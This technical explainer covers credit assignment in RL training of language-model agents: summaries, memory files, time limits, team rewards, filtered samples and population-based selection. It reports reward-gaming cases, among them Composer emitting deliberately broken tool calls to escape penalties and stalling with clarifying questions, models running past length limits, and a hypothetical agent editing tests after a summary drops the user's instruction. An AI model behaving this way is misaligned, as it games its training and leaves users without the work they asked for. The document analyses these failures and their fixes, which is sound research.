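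IGPO's logarithm makes training favour less risky replies. Suppose one reply leaves the chance of success at 50%, while another raises it to 95% half the time and lowers it to 10% the other half. The second reply has a higher average chance of success, 52.5%. But the average logarithm of that chance is −0.69 for the first reply and −1.18 for the second, so IGPO favours the first.

PURE was designed for reasoning steps, where it prevents high scores on other steps from making up for an error. Applied to the sales example, it would give asking 0.3 and answering 0.2, so it would favour asking. It would also rank a conversation that scored 0.4 on both turns above one that scored 0.3 and then 0.9.

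Other methods keep the usual advantage and change how much each token counts. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that reason at length before each short action. In the puzzle game Sokoban, about 96% of a 3-billion-parameter model's tokens were reasoning. The paper's method, ActFocus, reduces the weight on reasoning tokens and increases it on action tokens, especially where a frozen reference model is uncertain. With PPO, this raised the success rate in Sokoban from 26.2% to 37.5%.

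ActFocus doesn't lengthen the window. Within a reasoning or action section, a token's weight depends only on the text before it. All the tokens the model could choose at that point therefore get the same weight, and the better choice still gets more credit. The method does more than reduce noise, because all the tokens train the same parameters, and action tokens have more influence when their updates conflict with those from reasoning tokens. If developers set the reasoning weight to zero, reasoning that led to a better action would get no direct credit.

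Su and Wen (2026), in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, make a larger change for agents that type commands into a terminal. Their method, A³, starts from one final score per attempt and adds two signals for each turn. One subtracts the average score of other attempts that used a similar command at the same turn. This average depends on the chosen command, so it isn't a proper baseline. If searching a file leads to success 80% of the time and editing it immediately leads to success 20% of the time, the signal averages zero for both commands. It therefore can't reward searching more than editing, and mainly adds weight to differences among similar commands.

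The other signal does compare different kinds of command, by subtracting the average score of all attempts with a similar history. A³ then adds the signals and passes the total through tanh, which compresses large values. This discourages commands that usually do badly but occasionally do very well. If a command has an advantage of +3 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise, its average advantage is zero before tanh is applied and about −0.32 after.

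A changed objective can still lead to better results. On text-answer tasks in Su and Wen's own benchmark, A³ gave exactly the right answer 46.5% of the time, compared with 24.0% for GiGPO with the same 14-billion-parameter model. Those agents had at most six steps per task. The squashing could matter more in tasks with many more steps and rarer successes, because a strategy that usually fails but sometimes succeeds would lose much of its credit.

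## Long tasks that span many context windows and several agents

Many agents now take far more than the six steps that Su and Wen allowed. According to Zhang's survey, software repair tasks in SWE-bench take 20 to 100 turns or more and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. Tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer, take 50 to 100 turns and up to a million tokens.

A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can read at once. When a task outgrows the window, the software has to drop or condense some of the earlier text. The agent's earlier actions can then affect the final score only through something that survives, such as a summary or a changed file.

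### How Composer 2 carries credit through summaries

Cassano and Rush, in *Training Composer for longer horizons*, describe how Cursor's coding model works past this limit, both in training and in use:

1. Composer works on the task until its context reaches a fixed number of tokens.
2. The software inserts a request to summarise the context.
3. Composer reasons about what to keep and writes a summary.
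4. Composer continues from a new context, which contains the summary and some further information, such as the remaining tasks and the number of earlier summaries.

The loop can repeat several times, and the whole chain is one episode. Cursor applies the final reward to every token Composer wrote in the chain, including the summaries. The reward for a summary therefore depends on what happens through the end of the task, even if that is several contexts later.

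Suppose Composer is fixing a bug, and its summary mentions a faulty configuration file half the time. If the task succeeds 70% of the time when the summary mentions the file and 40% when it doesn't, the average reward is 0.55. With that as the baseline, mentioning the file earns an average credit of +0.15 and leaving it out earns −0.15.

This credit comes through the log-probability route. Within one context, the derivative route also credits the computation on early tokens for helping with later ones. It can't do so across a summary, because the new context contains the summary's text but not the hidden states of the text that the summary replaced.

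In one test, an early version of Composer worked for 170 turns to get the video game *Doom* running on a simulated processor. It condensed more than 100,000 tokens into a summary of about 1,000, listing what it had built, which errors it had fixed and what was still broken. These details are useful only for later work, so if credit assignment stopped at the summary, training wouldn't reward the model for including them.

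Assigning credit over a long span can also reward a summary for leaving out something important. Suppose a user tells the agent not to edit the tests, but the reward depends only on whether they pass. If a summary omits the instruction, the agent may later edit the tests so that they pass, and training would then make such omissions more likely.

### Summaries that receive no credit

Other agents get their summaries from a separate prompt or model that training leaves unchanged. The final reward still depends on the summary, but the update has no term for the summary's tokens. The agent can learn to cope with poor summaries, or to state important facts in a way the summariser tends to keep.

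Cassano and Rush compared Composer's summaries with those from a carefully tuned prompt thousands of tokens long. The tuned prompt's summaries averaged more than 5,000 tokens. Composer was given little more than "Please summarize the conversation". Its summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens and halved the error that summarising caused on Cursor's benchmark. The two methods differed in their prompts as well as their training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of credit assignment.

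Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, ran a closer test on two GLM models from the Chinese company Z.ai. Both versions of each model trained with summaries, but in one version a loss mask removed the summary tokens from the update. The table shows the percentage of coding tasks that each version solved:

| Model | Benchmark | Summaries masked | Summaries credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | SWE-bench Verified | 54.5 | 56.0 |
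| GLM-4.7-Flash | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 12.4 | 20.2 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | SWE-bench Verified | 64.5 | 66.4 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 21.7 | 26.2 |

The differences on SWE-bench Verified are small, and for GLM-4.5-Air the difference is smaller than the masked version's variation between runs. The Terminal-Bench results are stronger evidence. GLM-4.5-Air's summaries also became longer and more detailed during training when they received credit, and shorter when they didn't. The masked summaries could still change because the same weights produce the agent's other outputs.

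Li and colleagues also tested SUPO, a method that gives every part of an attempt the same advantage. GLM-4.5-Air trained with SUPO solved 61.8% of the SWE-bench tasks and 21.3% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, fewer than it solved when trained with CompactionRL, which uses a value function as PPO does.

CompactionRL processes each context separately and places a copy of the final reward at the end of each one, which makes early work look closer to the outcome than it was. To correct this, it multiplies each token's advantage by (γλ)ᴺ, where N is the number of trained tokens in later contexts. If γλ is 0.9999 and N is 20,000, the advantage shrinks to about 14% of its original size. Without the correction, GLM-4.5-Air's scores fell to 63.0% and 22.5%.

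The correction may have a side effect, because a summary influences how much work follows it. A summary that leads to a long failure gets a smaller penalty than one that leads to a quick failure. This resembles the bias from dividing by response length.

### Adding a signal with a shorter window

Many actions, and perhaps further summaries, separate a summary from the final reward. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) therefore adds a reward that depends only on what the agent does before the next summary. This reward is higher when the probabilities of the agent's actions given the summary are closer to their probabilities given the full history. A stop-gradient on the full-history probabilities prevents the update from closing the gap by changing them.

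RECAP also trains the agent to act after each summary as it would with the full history. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the combination beat training on the final reward alone by 4.6 percentage points on a web research benchmark and 4.3 on SWE-bench Verified.

The added reward favours summaries that preserve the agent's behaviour, whether or not that behaviour was good. A summary may lose some of this reward by omitting a misleading error message that would have led the agent to try an approach that fails. The final reward can still favour the omission, so the result depends on how heavily the developers weight the two rewards.

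Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a similar problem with small mistakes. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist and then makes hundreds of valid calls, the error barely affects the final reward. Cursor inserts a hint at the faulty turn, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities. For that turn only, it then trains the model to give similar probabilities without the hint. The final reward still applies to the whole attempt, but this extra signal doesn't depend on what happens after that turn.

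### Notes and memory files

An agent can also keep information in a file. Suppose a coding agent writes a note at turn 5 that the payment tests need a running database. At turn 80, two summaries later, it reads the note, starts the database and passes the tests. If the final reward applies to the whole chain, the note's tokens from turn 5 get credit for the pass, even though they left the context long before turn 80.

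If the note is read only in tomorrow's session, and that session is a separate episode, today's update contains no reward that depends on the note. Any influence between the episodes must then come by some other route.

| What uses the note | What the update credits the note for |
|---|---|
| The same agent, later in the same context | Its effect on the final reward |
| The same agent, after a summary but in the same episode | Its effect on the final reward, if that reward applies to the whole chain |
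| A later session that is a separate episode | Nothing |
| A judge that scores the note as part of today's reward | The judge's score |

Training can even discourage an agent from writing notes for later sessions. Cursor's effort penalty slightly reduces the agent's reward when it writes a file. If the file helps only a later session, the update includes the penalty but not the benefit. The agent might still write such notes out of a habit it learned on tasks where notes helped within the episode. Engineers who want to reward these notes directly can put both sessions in one episode and apply the final reward to both.

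The reward can also depend on information that the agent has removed from its context. Context-1, a search agent from Chroma, removes documents to make room for new ones. According to *How Kimi, Cursor, and Chroma Train Agentic Models with RL* (2026), the software keeps the full record for scoring and rewards the agent for every relevant document it found, including those it later removed. Without this reward, the agent learned to run one broad search and stop.

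### What happens at a time limit

Training runs usually limit the number of turns or tokens in an attempt, so the code needs a rule for handling unfinished attempts. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli et al., 2017) showed that this rule can determine whether the agent learns to take into account what comes after the limit. The paper analyzes methods that use a value function V to estimate a step's worth as r + γV(next).

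When a task has really ended, no further reward follows, so the estimate is just r. A common mistake is to use just r at a time limit too, which teaches the agent that nothing after the limit matters. Pardo and colleagues instead keep the γV(next) term at the limit, a method they call partial-episode bootstrapping.

A coding agent on its last permitted turn might have two options. It can patch one test, which earns 0.3 now and leaves the code in a state worth another 0.1 later, or begin a proper repair, which earns nothing now but leaves the code in a state worth 0.8. If the training code treats the turn limit as a true end, patching is worth 0.3 and repairing 0, so training favours the patch. If it instead adds the estimated future value without discounting, patching is worth 0.4 and repairing 0.8, so training favours the repair.

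Pardo and colleagues saw both kinds of behaviour in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. When training treated the 300-step limit as the end and the robot knew how much time remained, it learned to dive forward at the last moment. It would have fallen over if the simulation had continued. When training instead included the estimated value of what would follow the limit, a robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

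An agent can exploit the end of an episode only if it can tell that the end is near. In another test, the agent could stay put for no reward or jump into a trap, which gave a reward of 1 and then a penalty of 1 at every later step. An agent that knew the remaining time could learn to wait and jump on the last step, but for one that didn't, the best policy was never to jump. Language agents often have some indication of the time left. Context-1's software reports how much of its token budget it has used after every turn, and Composer's new context includes the number of earlier summaries.

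Adding an estimate of future value helps only if the estimate is reliable. Hopper's position at step 200 resembles positions it was in at step 50, and the value function has learned from training what usually follows those. A codebase after 200 turns of work may not resemble anything from earlier in an episode, and the value function then has little to base its prediction on. GRPO has no value function, so it scores unfinished attempts only on what the agent has achieved so far, unless developers add an estimate of future value or leave those attempts out.

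### Who gains from helping in a team

With several agents, credit also depends on which agent's tokens receive each score. Suppose agent A finds the relevant code and agent B writes the fix. If A takes time to explain the code to B, A's score on its own subtask falls from 1.0 to 0.9, but the chance that B's fix works rises from 0.4 to 0.8.

| Who learns, and from which score | A doesn't explain | A explains | Training favours |
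|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents, from the final result | 0.4 | 0.8 | A explaining |
| Each agent, from its own subtask | 1.0 | 0.9 | A not explaining |
| Only a coordinator, from the final result | 0.4 | 0.8 | The coordinator asking A to explain |

When agents A and B share a reward, A gains from helping B, and B gains from telling A what it needs. But A gets credit when B succeeds by luck, and B is penalized when A makes a mistake. Any part of B's result that A can't influence adds noise to A's training signal but cancels out on average. An agent that slacks off lowers its own expected reward only to the extent that it hurts the team's result.

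Rewarding each subtask separately avoids much of this noise, but A then gains nothing from helping B unless A's own score depends on it. A can even score higher by leaving difficult work for B. Developers can reduce this problem by scoring how useful A's handover was, although this also rewards A for pleasing whoever judges the handover.

Research on credit in teams is still thin. Only four of the 56 credit-assignment methods in Zhang's survey are for several agents.

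### Kimi K2.5's trained coordinator

*Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained a coordinator that can create helper agents, give them subtasks and combine their answers. The helpers come from fixed checkpoints, and training updates exclude their tokens, treating their answers like observations from the environment. Moonshot froze the helpers because whether the final answer is correct is not a reliable measure of how well each helper did.

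Training therefore rewards the coordinator for anything that makes the helpers more useful, such as giving clear instructions. The helpers aren't updated, so this training doesn't reward them for helping the coordinator or one another, and any willingness they have to cooperate comes from their earlier training.

The coordinator's reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

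Here r_perf scores the final result, r_parallel rewards the coordinator for creating helpers, and r_finish rewards it when helpers complete their subtasks. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are unrelated to PPO's λ. Moonshot added r_parallel because the coordinator tended to do everything itself. Alone, r_parallel would encourage the coordinator to create helpers with pointless assignments, which r_finish is meant to prevent. The coordinator might still gain from assigning very easy subtasks, but Moonshot reduces both weights to zero during training, so that eventually only r_perf remains.

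Moonshot also limits an attempt by its "critical steps", which count the coordinator's steps plus those of the slowest helper in each parallel group. Suppose the coordinator takes one step to start three helpers. If they take 10, 10 and 40 steps, the stage counts as 41. If they take 20 each, it counts as 21, although the total work is the same. The coordinator therefore gains from dividing the work evenly.

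On broad search tasks, the team ran up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent and raised a combined measure of accuracy and completeness from 72.8% to 79.0%. These figures don't separate the benefit of training the coordinator from the benefit of having more agents.

Other systems train one component to work with frozen ones. The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) describes AgentFlow, which coordinates mostly frozen models that use tools, check results and write solutions. It also covers a search planner whose reward depends partly on how a frozen model rates its plans. Training therefore rewards that planner for plans the frozen model rates highly, as well as for plans that work.

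### What laboratories disclose about episode length

Public figures give only a rough idea of how long training episodes are. Li and colleagues gave their two models context windows of 64,000 and 80,000 tokens and allowed up to three summaries per attempt, so an attempt could reach about 256,000 tokens for one model and 320,000 for the other. Z.ai also used CompactionRL to train its much larger GLM-5.2, but these limits come from the experiments on the two smaller models.

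Cursor says that Composer 2.5's training attempts can span hundreds of thousands of tokens. Neither that announcement nor Cassano and Rush's account gives a maximum episode length. Cassano and Rush tested triggers of 40,000 and 80,000 tokens, but these determine when Composer writes a summary, not when the episode ends.

Moonshot reports that Kimi K2.5 can run up to 100 helpers and 1,500 coordinated steps, and its successor K2.6 up to 300 helpers and 4,000 steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a May 2026 survey, treats these figures as evidence of what the products can do, not as a reproducible description of training. K2.5 is the only industrial system it covers whose developers explicitly disclose training the coordinator with reinforcement learning. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes how to create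 helper agents, but the survey doesn't count this as evidence that Anthropic trained a coordinator with reinforcement learning.

Token counts also don't show how much real time a window covers. When Cursor trains on live users, it usually receives feedback within an hour of a suggested edit. It expects future agents to work in the background and return to the user every few hours or less often. A rating of the finished work could then credit decisions the agent made hours earlier.

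## Training examples that are filtered, masked or cut short

Training software often discards some of a model's attempts before the update, for example because a tool call was malformed, a response hit the length limit, or a sample came from an outdated version of the model. If the model's own output can cause the software to discard an attempt, the discard rule is part of the training objective rather than just data cleaning, because it affects how that output is rewarded.

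### How Composer avoided penalties

Jackson and colleagues report that when Cursor trained Composer on live users, it originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls. Composer learned to emit broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples never earned a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping the examples and counting them as negative.

A second problem arose from the reward itself, without any discarding. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and code it didn't write couldn't lower that reward, so Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor does want the model to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a fix, the model would have edited far less often. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring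 and changed the reward function.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users supply the feedback, because those users are trying to get work done. The discard rule removed this protection because it excluded from the update the examples in which a broken call let a user down.

When training Composer 2, Cursor sometimes checks tool arguments more strictly than in normal use, to encourage precision. Under the old discard rule, stricter checks would have given the model more ways to avoid a penalty.

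### What a discarded attempt earns

Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1, and the model succeeds at a task 20% of the time. A valid attempt has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. A broken call contributes 0 because the software discards it.

Let q be the probability that the one-weight model from earlier makes a valid attempt instead of a broken call. Without a baseline, the average gradient is

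q × (1 − q) × (−0.6)

which is −0.15 at q = 0.5. A broken call that stayed in the data with a reward of 0 would lead to the same gradient. The table compares this rule with Cursor's fix:

| Chance of success | Expected reward of an attempt | Gradient towards attempting, broken calls discarded | Gradient towards attempting, broken calls scored −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.6 | −0.15 | +0.10 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | +0.25 |
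| 80% | +0.6 | +0.15 | +0.40 |

Discarding broken calls discourages attempts only when the model is more likely to fail than succeed, which matches what Cursor saw. Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate, but the same pattern could arise without any plan if training made attempts less likely when a task looks hard.

Broken calls gain probability only indirectly, when training makes attempts less likely and so shifts probability to the alternatives. If the model has several alternatives, broken calls may gain only a little.

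### Why the baseline matters

If the baseline is the average reward of the retained samples, it is −0.6 in this example. Attempts then have an average advantage of zero, and training no longer favours broken calls. If the baseline also counts discarded calls as zeros, it is −0.3 at q = 0.5. Attempts then have an average advantage of −0.3 and the gradient is −0.075, so training still favours broken calls.

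Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, derive the general rule for a single prompt. With an accurate baseline from the retained samples alone, the update raises the average reward of samples that the software retains. With a baseline from all samples, the update has an extra term:

(average reward of retained samples − average reward of all samples) × ∇ log P(retained)

Here the difference in brackets is −0.6 − (−0.3) = −0.3, so the extra term makes retention less likely.

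Using only retained samples for the baseline isn't a reliable fix. Suppose the model first searches the code and finds the relevant file half the time. It then succeeds on 80% of attempts with the file and 20% without it. If success earns 1 and failure earns −1, the average reward is 0 when the model always makes an attempt. Attempts without the file average −0.6, so training favours breaking the call when the model hasn't found the file. If the model did this every time, the average retained reward would rise from 0 to 0.6, but the model would complete fewer tasks.

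The same problem arises if the baseline averages over easy and hard requests. Training on live users probably requires a baseline like this, since a user rarely sends the same request several times.

A retained-only baseline wouldn't have solved the problem with clarifying questions either, because the questions stayed in the update. If the model asks half the time and a question earns 0, the baseline is −0.3. Each question then has an advantage of +0.3, so training reinforces it directly.

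*When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (2026), a paper on training robots, shows that masking part of a failed attempt leaves the average update unchanged if the masked terms average zero given what remains. For example, if a robot drops a part out of reach, its later actions can't affect the outcome, so penalising them only adds noise. Cursor's rule doesn't meet this condition, because broken calls with a score of −1 would have contributed +0.25 to the gradient at q = 0.5, which is the gap between the last two columns of the table.

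### Responses over the length limit

If a response reaches the maximum length, the software cuts it off, usually before the final answer. By default, developers score it as a failure. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that this can penalise sound reasoning just for being long. When its developers masked these responses, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 30% to 36%.

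They later added a gradual length penalty, which starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches −1 at 20,480. This discourages excessive length without a sudden drop in reward at the limit. The mask alone has the same weakness as Cursor's discard rule, because a model that is likely to answer wrongly can avoid the penalty for a wrong answer by continuing until the software cuts it off.

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) tested whether masking helps. A model's overall accuracy is the share of responses it completes times its accuracy on those. For example, completing 60% of responses with 50% accuracy gives 30% overall, while completing 40% with 60% accuracy gives only 24%. Skywork's developers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens and compared three treatments:

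| Treatment of cut-off responses | Share cut off | Accuracy of completed responses | Overall training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored as failures | Fell | Fell sharply at first | Rose |
| Masked, but counted in the baseline | Fell less | Fell sharply at first | Rose |
| Masked and left out of the baseline | Rose | Rose | Fell |

The report calls the last result "a form of reward hacking". When the developers later allowed about 32,000 tokens, all three models were equally accurate. The model trained without a mask also used fewer tokens, so Skywork's final method has no mask.

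Zhou and colleagues saw a more extreme version of this with PPO when they trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on coding problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens. When they removed cut-off responses from both the policy update and the value function's training, completed responses scored better, but the share of responses cut off approached 100%. The value function had learned to predict the average reward of completed responses, so nothing in the update directly discouraged the model from exceeding the limit.

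Keeping the cut-off responses in the value function's training worked better. If 60% of responses are complete and average 0.5, and the cut-off 40% score 0, the average over all responses is 0.3. The difference in the extra term is 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2, which favours finishing. In the tool-call example, the same kind of baseline favoured broken calls because a discarded call counted as 0, while the average attempt scored below 0.

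Even with this correction, two of three training runs collapsed, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to noise in the value function's training. Runs with no filter, which scored every cut-off response as a failure, also collapsed repeatedly.

Masking seems to work better with shorter length limits. *Part I* (2025), a study of common training techniques, found substantial benefits at 8,000 tokens, but at 20,000 masking led to longer responses. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) also found that masking helped at 8,000 tokens, while training without it worked better at 32,000. One reason may be that a short limit cuts off useful reasoning more often, while responses that reach a long limit are more often unproductive. Skywork's results at 8,000 tokens don't fit this pattern.

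A more selective mask may avoid some of these problems. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), a study of coding models, masking 30% of cut-off responses made outputs grow about as fast as masking all of them. Masking a cut-off response only if it was neither wrong nor repetitive made training more stable and improved final performance. Under this rule, a model can't escape a penalty by repeating itself until it reaches the length limit.

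Cursor doesn't mask overlong attempts when training Composer 2, because the evidence on masking is mixed and it saw no benefit in its own small-scale tests. Few attempts reach the length limit anyway because of Composer's summaries.

### Groups in which every attempt scores the same

As noted earlier, GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts with identical rewards. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that all G attempts are right or all are wrong is

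pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

With eight attempts, the chance that all succeed or all fail is about 0.8% for a problem the model solves half the time and 66% for one it solves 5% of the time. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* applies this calculation to 215,608 mathematics problems, using solve rates from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With groups of eight, the model would learn nothing from 44% of the groups.

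DAPO discards groups in which every response gets the same reward, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. This raised the AIME score from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any one of its techniques. Unlike an example with a broken tool call, a group with identical rewards would have contributed nothing to the update. If every group counts equally, replacing these groups makes the average update larger but doesn't change its direction.

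*Learning from Hard Prompts* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that the filter penalises wrong answers too heavily on hard problems. With eight attempts and a 10% chance of success, the filter multiplies the average advantage of a wrong answer by 1.92 and leaves that of a right answer almost unchanged. The average changes because the filter removes wrong answers whose advantage was zero. About 52% of the wrong answers remain, and 0.52 × 1.92 is about 1, so their total contribution stays roughly the same. Gan and colleagues also doubled the advantages of right answers on hard problems, which improved average accuracy by about 5% on two models. Doubling them changes the objective, so the improvement doesn't show that the filter was biased.

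The filter can remove useful credit if it checks only part of the reward. DAPO's filter checks whether the answers are correct, but the reward also includes the length penalty. Suppose all eight answers are right and two are long enough to be penalised. Their rewards differ, so an update would favour the shorter answers, but the filter discards the group. The length penalty therefore has no effect on problems that the model solves every time.

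While a problem is left out of training, the model can get worse at it without those failures affecting the update. In one stage of training, *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* removed coding problems that the previous epoch's model had solved on every attempt.

### How to check the filters in a training run

Developers have a strong reason to filter or shorten attempts, because generating them is slow. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) measured that generation takes between about half and more than 90% of the time for a training step.

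Many systems save time by generating new attempts while the model is still updating, and discard attempts that are too old. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) found that this can remove hard problems more often than easy ones, because attempts at hard problems tend to be older. Training reward may then rise partly because the remaining problems are easier. *RollVerify* (2026) instead discards attempts based on how much their probabilities differ between the model that wrote them and the one being trained. This made training more stable than filtering by age, but a strict threshold discarded many attempts.

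A developer can check for these problems as follows:

1. List every filter between generation and the update, including parser errors, crashes, time limits, length limits, age limits, group filters and missing user feedback.
2. For each filter, ask whether the model can trigger it. A network failure may be outside the model's control, but a program it writes could crash the test environment by using up the memory.
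3. Work out whether a discarded sample still affects the baseline, and what reward it counts as there.
4. Compare that treatment with the reward for an honest failure. If failing costs more than triggering the filter, training may favour triggering it on hard tasks.
5. Look for acceptable outputs that avoid the penalty without triggering a filter, such as a question in place of an edit.
6. Track how often each filter removes a sample, separately for easy and hard tasks. Track the average reward with and without the discarded samples too, since the reward of retained samples can rise while overall performance falls.
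7. If the model can trigger a filter to avoid a penalty, keep those samples and score them as failures, unless the terms that the filter removes average zero.

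## Effects that cross episodes through model selection, shared environments and retraining

Developers choose which trained models to keep, and this choice can favour effects that no update credits. Suppose a company trains 16 copies of a coding assistant from different random starting points and gives each its own projects for a month. One copy happens to leave tidy files, which make its later tasks easier. No update credits it for this, because each task is a separate episode, but it ends the month with the highest average score, so the company releases it. Choosing by average score could also favour a copy whose users had learned to send it only easy requests.

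Krueger and colleagues tested this kind of selection in 2020, on learners far simpler than a language model. They use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change that a system causes in its own inputs. Such a change can be good, as when a collision alert changes the crash data by preventing crashes. They tested whether a learner comes to cause a shift that raises its score in a way its designers didn't intend.

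### Two small tests

In the first test, the learner predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero and the loss is the squared error, so the best prediction for each at the present step is 0. But if the second prediction is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly 0 at the next step, which makes it easy to predict.

Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Predicting 0 for both then gives an average loss of 2 per step. Raising the second prediction to just over 0.5 adds 0.25 to the current step's loss on average but reduces the next step's by 1, so a learner that always did this would have an average loss of about 1.25. There is therefore an incentive to raise the second prediction, but each update uses only the current step's loss, which is lowest on average when that prediction is 0. A learner fails the test to the extent that its second prediction goes above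 0.5.

The second test is the version of Carlsmith's game mentioned earlier, a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. Its reward depends on what it does now and what it did one step ago:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | +0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The test sets the discount factor γ to 0, and defecting counts as a pass because the designers want a short-sighted agent. The agent can't observe its last action, and its whole policy is one weight passed through a sigmoid.

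### What population-based training changed

Plain learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel. Every T steps, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The copies include the weights, so the loop can select a behaviour directly.

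Learners trained this way often failed, although the losses and rewards were the same as before. Failures were more common with large populations and short intervals. A large population is more likely to contain a learner that happens to cooperate a lot, and short intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy it. Although the best learners can at most double in number each round, a trait that always puts its learner at the top can spread from one learner in 1,000 to the whole population in 12 rounds.

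Surprisingly, agents cooperated even when T was 1. The outer loop then ranks them on a single step's reward, which can't include the benefit that cooperating brings one step later. Krueger and colleagues explain this with five agents that don't learn between rounds. All five cooperate until agent 1 switches to defecting. Here is how the example can continue, with ties broken arbitrarily:

| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3–5 | What the outer loop does next |
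|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, +0.5 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies agent 1 over agent 2 |
| 2 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, +0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies agent 2 over agent 1 |
| 3 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator over agent 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator over agent 1 |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator over agent 2 |

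After step 5, every agent cooperates again. A defector gains 0.5 once and then loses 0.5 at every later step. An agent that defects now probably defected at the previous step too, so its current reward reflects its own earlier behaviour.

### A longer horizon and a correlation

Population-based training could therefore favour cooperation for two reasons. With longer intervals, it compares agents after their earlier actions have had time to affect them. Whatever the interval, it can also exploit the correlation between an agent's present policy and the situation its past actions created. Krueger and colleagues ran a control experiment for each reason.

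To test the longer horizon, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop of REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. The outer loop adjusted the weights to raise the total reward over the last T steps, while the inner loop still used γ = 0. Agents cooperated only when T was greater than 1. With T = 2, cooperating at the first step can raise the reward at the second, and the total includes both rewards, so the outer loop credits an effect that the inner loop ignores.

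A test of the correlation used Q-learning with γ = 0 and no outer loop. The agent averages the rewards that followed each action and picks the action with the higher average, except that it picks at random 10% of the time. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time.

The averages mislead the agent because it doesn't record what it did at the previous step. Half of the random picks match its usual action anyway, so it departs from its habit 5% of the time. The expected rewards are then:

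| The agent's habit at the time | Reward for defecting | Reward for cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly cooperating | +0.45 | −0.05 |
| Mostly defecting | −0.45 | −0.95 |

Defecting is better by 0.5 in both rows, but most of the agent's experience of cooperating comes from the top row, and most of its experience of defecting comes from the bottom row. When the agent averages each action's rewards across both rows, the two actions can look equally good, an example of Simpson's paradox. In the runs that failed, both averages stayed near −0.07. If the average for defecting becomes higher, the agent switches to defecting, gains 0.5 once, and then gets −0.5 repeatedly until that average drops and it switches back to cooperating.

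Cooperation persists even though no part of this calculation credits it for the next step's reward. But this failure occurred in only 10 of 30 runs, including the first five, and only when the agent started with one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and began as if it had just cooperated. Without that kind of start, the agent always learned to defect. When the failure did occur, it lasted even when Krueger and colleagues extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000.

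### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, which runs N learners in N copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. If a learner cooperates, the next learner in that copy gets the benefit, so cooperating no longer improves a learner's rank. When N is larger than the interval, no learner returns to a copy before the outer loop compares them.

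In both tests, this reduced the behaviour to nearly the level of plain learners. It also stopped every Q-learning agent from settling into cooperation. The main exception was a population of 10 with an interval of one step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

It did not work in a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing someone an article increases that type of user's interest in similar articles, and users return more often if they like what they see. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks. Krueger and colleagues compared ordinary training with population-based training that selected for accuracy among 20 recommenders every ten steps.

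Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but the audience also changed faster, and users' interests shifted further overall. A second comparison used recommenders of equal accuracy, because a more accurate recommender might change its audience more in any case. The recommenders from population-based training caused more change than the others above 60% accuracy and less below it. Audience change is built into the simulation, so the results show only that an outer loop can increase it.

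Context swapping had no clear effect on how fast or how much the audience changed under population-based training. Without population-based training, it mainly made learning harder. The copies of the environment develop different audiences, and a recommender that suits one may do badly with the next. Context swapping also depends on having environments similar enough to exchange.

### Outer loops in language-model development

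Language-model developers also compare whole models and settings, and what they measure determines which effects the comparison can favour:

| Outer loop | What developers compare | Effects across episodes that it can favour |
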